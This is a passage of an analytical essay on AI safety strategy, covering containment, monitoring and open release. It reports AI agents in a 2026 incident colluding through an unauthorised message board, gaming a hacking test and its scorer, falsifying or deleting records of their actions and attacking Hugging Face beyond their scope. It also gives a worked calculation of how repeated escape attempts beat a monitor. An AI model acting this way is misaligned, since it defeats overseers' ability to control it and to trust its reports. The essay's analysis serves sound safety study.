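Security can protect a developer's lead of a few months, which would be valuable if the developer already knew how to align its model and only needed time to do it. But Shah and colleagues call misalignment an open problem, which suggests that nobody knows how yet. In that case, no one can say whether a few months would be enough.

Containment is a more direct answer to the critique, because it is meant to work whatever the model's goals are. Shah and colleagues propose testing it by having a team instruct or retrain the model to cause harm, in a setting where it can do no real damage, and checking whether the defences stop it. If they do, the developer has some evidence that it can use the model safely without being sure of the model's goals. The developer may also catch misbehaviour early enough to learn how to train the next model better.

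How much protection monitoring gives depends on what the developer does after it catches the model misbehaving. Suppose a monitor stops 99 per cent of a model's attempts to escape, and the attempts are independent. If the developer shuts the model down the first time it catches one, the model has a 1 per cent chance of getting out. If the developer blocks each attempt but lets the model keep running, and it makes 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

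The real figure is likely to change as models improve. Supervising a system gets harder as it becomes more capable than its supervisors, which is why Shah and colleagues want AI to help. They also point out that an AI monitor may be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. A developer that uses copies of one model to monitor each other has the same problem Carlson would have with 500 identical AGIs.

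Containment also conflicts with the reasons for building AGI. A company that wants an AI to manage its accounts has to give it access to them, and each new permission gives a misaligned system something else to misuse. The developer could refuse to sell such a system, but other developers would be tempted to sell theirs. Security can therefore make one careful developer's badly aligned model much less dangerous for a while, but it also makes the model less useful.

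### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face tested both training and containment. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated it for six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A post of the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to trick the program that scored them.

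TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that they found ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. It also quotes a security expert who blames about 200 impossible tasks. The agents could not pass these tasks honestly, so they looked for another way.

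OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents. According to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026), the agents' activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI's staff repaired the weakness, cleared the message board and resumed the tests without understanding the wider significance of what they had found. They had blocked one attempt but had not shut the model down, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

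The attack can be read as a failure of containment, because without a route to the internet the agents could not have harmed Hugging Face, whatever their goals. OpenAI has since promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation, more monitoring of the agents' reasoning and faster pauses when an alarm goes off. It had also been running the models with reduced safeguards to test their capabilities, so their behaviour may not be typical of the products it sells.

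On the other reading, the agents should not have attempted the attack. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that many of them acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test and, with few exceptions, took part anyway. Agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, thinks this suggests that the problem has deeper causes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

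The two readings are compatible. The attack required agents that would break the rules and a system that let them, so better work on either might have prevented it. The agents were trying to get a good score, which fits specification gaming better than a secret long-term plan. The attack is strong evidence that training is unreliable, but only weak evidence for the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. It also shows that a model can attack another company without having a long-term plan.

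At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Nobody has explained why that agent refused when so many others joined in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. If the cause is simple, developers may be able to correct it in training, which would weaken the critique considerably.

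Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The incorrect setup favours the containment reading. The Indian Express mentions similar incidents at Meta and Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so these incidents can also happen at companies that favour openness.

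These incidents show that keeping a model closed isn't enough to make it safe, since the attack on Hugging Face happened without anyone stealing or publishing a model. The incidents don't show that open models would be safer. Someone running an open model that had the same aims might have worse containment than OpenAI, or none. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack, but that isn't evidence of what such a model would do if left alone.

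Keeping a model closed left OpenAI free to withhold it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A cautious developer ought to behave this way, but the episode also supports the critique, because one of the world's best-funded AI companies had trained a model for release and found that it still sometimes exceeded its instructions. A developer of open models could have made the same decision, but only before publishing the weights.

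### Does open release make loss of control worse?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks for lack of evidence that openness makes it worse. But they do name misalignment as a possible source of harm, and they adopt the companion framework's red lines for loss of control. A developer following their procedure would suspend the release of a model that crossed one of those lines, so the omission is less serious than it first appears.

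Their judgement is reasonable as a description of the evidence. The best-documented incident of 2026 involved agents inside OpenAI's test systems, and most of the agents' malicious activity came from a model OpenAI had never released. The most capable models are usually closed, so dangerous aims may well appear in them first. Open models also let outsiders look for such aims.

But openness could plausibly make loss of control worse. Under Google DeepMind's plan, if training fails to align a model, the remaining defence is to monitor it, limit its access and shut it down when necessary. The developer of a closed model can do this for all its customers, while each organisation that runs an open model has to do it for itself. If 1,000 organisations run the same misaligned model and 95 per cent of them monitor it properly, 50 don't. One of those 50 might be enough for loss of control if the model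 can copy itself elsewhere, and the developer can't withdraw an open model.

Tse and colleagues describe most of this mechanism themselves. They warn that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to everything people build on it, and that the flaw might be an ability to deceive the systems that monitor the model. They classify this as an accident risk. Such a flaw would cause limited harm in today's models, but it could contribute to a loss of control in a much more capable one.

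Whether the omission is justified depends on how much evidence a developer should wait for. Shah and colleagues argue that when the harm could be severe, developers can't wait to observe a problem before fixing it, and have to act on incomplete evidence. Tse and colleagues accept this for misuse, and want developers to test the worst version of a model that anyone could make. For loss of control, they would wait for evidence. That evidence would probably come from a model that people had already downloaded, so Shah and colleagues' more cautious rule makes better sense here too.

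### Harms from models that do as their users wish

Suppose developers learn to train every AGI to do exactly what its user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this could still lead to catastrophe. An AGI powerful enough to take over the world for its own purposes is powerful enough to do so for a person, and they doubt that anyone can be trusted with so much power.

Better alignment may increase the danger from people who use AI systems, even as it reduces the danger from the systems themselves. A would-be dictator could not rely on a misaligned AGI, because it might abandon a long and complicated plan halfway through. An obedient AGI would carry out the plan and adapt whenever the dictator's wishes changed.

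An AGI aligned with one group may ignore the interests of everyone else. In principle, a developer could avoid this by aligning it with everyone whose interests matter morally. But the same training methods also work for other aims. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model supplies much of the feedback for training, could make it easier to "train pernicious systems". Someone who obtains the weights of an AGI that serves humanity might use such a method to make it serve them alone.

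Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could reduce both dangers by building systems with limited goals, or by continuing to improve the defences that stop users from getting dangerous help. They also consider good governance essential. Security matters more when an AGI will obey whoever controls it, because such an AGI is worth more to a thief. But security leaves the AGI with the developer or the government, whose leaders may misuse it themselves.

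Some harms can occur without a malicious user, even when every user gets what they asked for. Shah and colleagues mention people who neglect their friends for AI companions, and a society that comes to rely on one assistant for its moral decisions, which could keep its present values from changing.

The largest harm of this kind would be a gradual loss of human control. Aguirre describes people arguing over whether AGI should practise law or run companies while it is already doing both. A company that puts an AGI in charge of a department may only want the work done better, but its competitors then have to do the same or lose business. He fears that by the time people demand stricter rules, no human institution will be able to change course quickly. He presents this as one possibility, and governments might act sooner than he expects.

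Making any single model more obedient would not prevent this, since none of the models has disobeyed. Shah and colleagues think better alignment could still help governments, because developers could then train models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely, such as a ban on manipulating voters. People would first have to agree on those rules, while they still made most of the important decisions.
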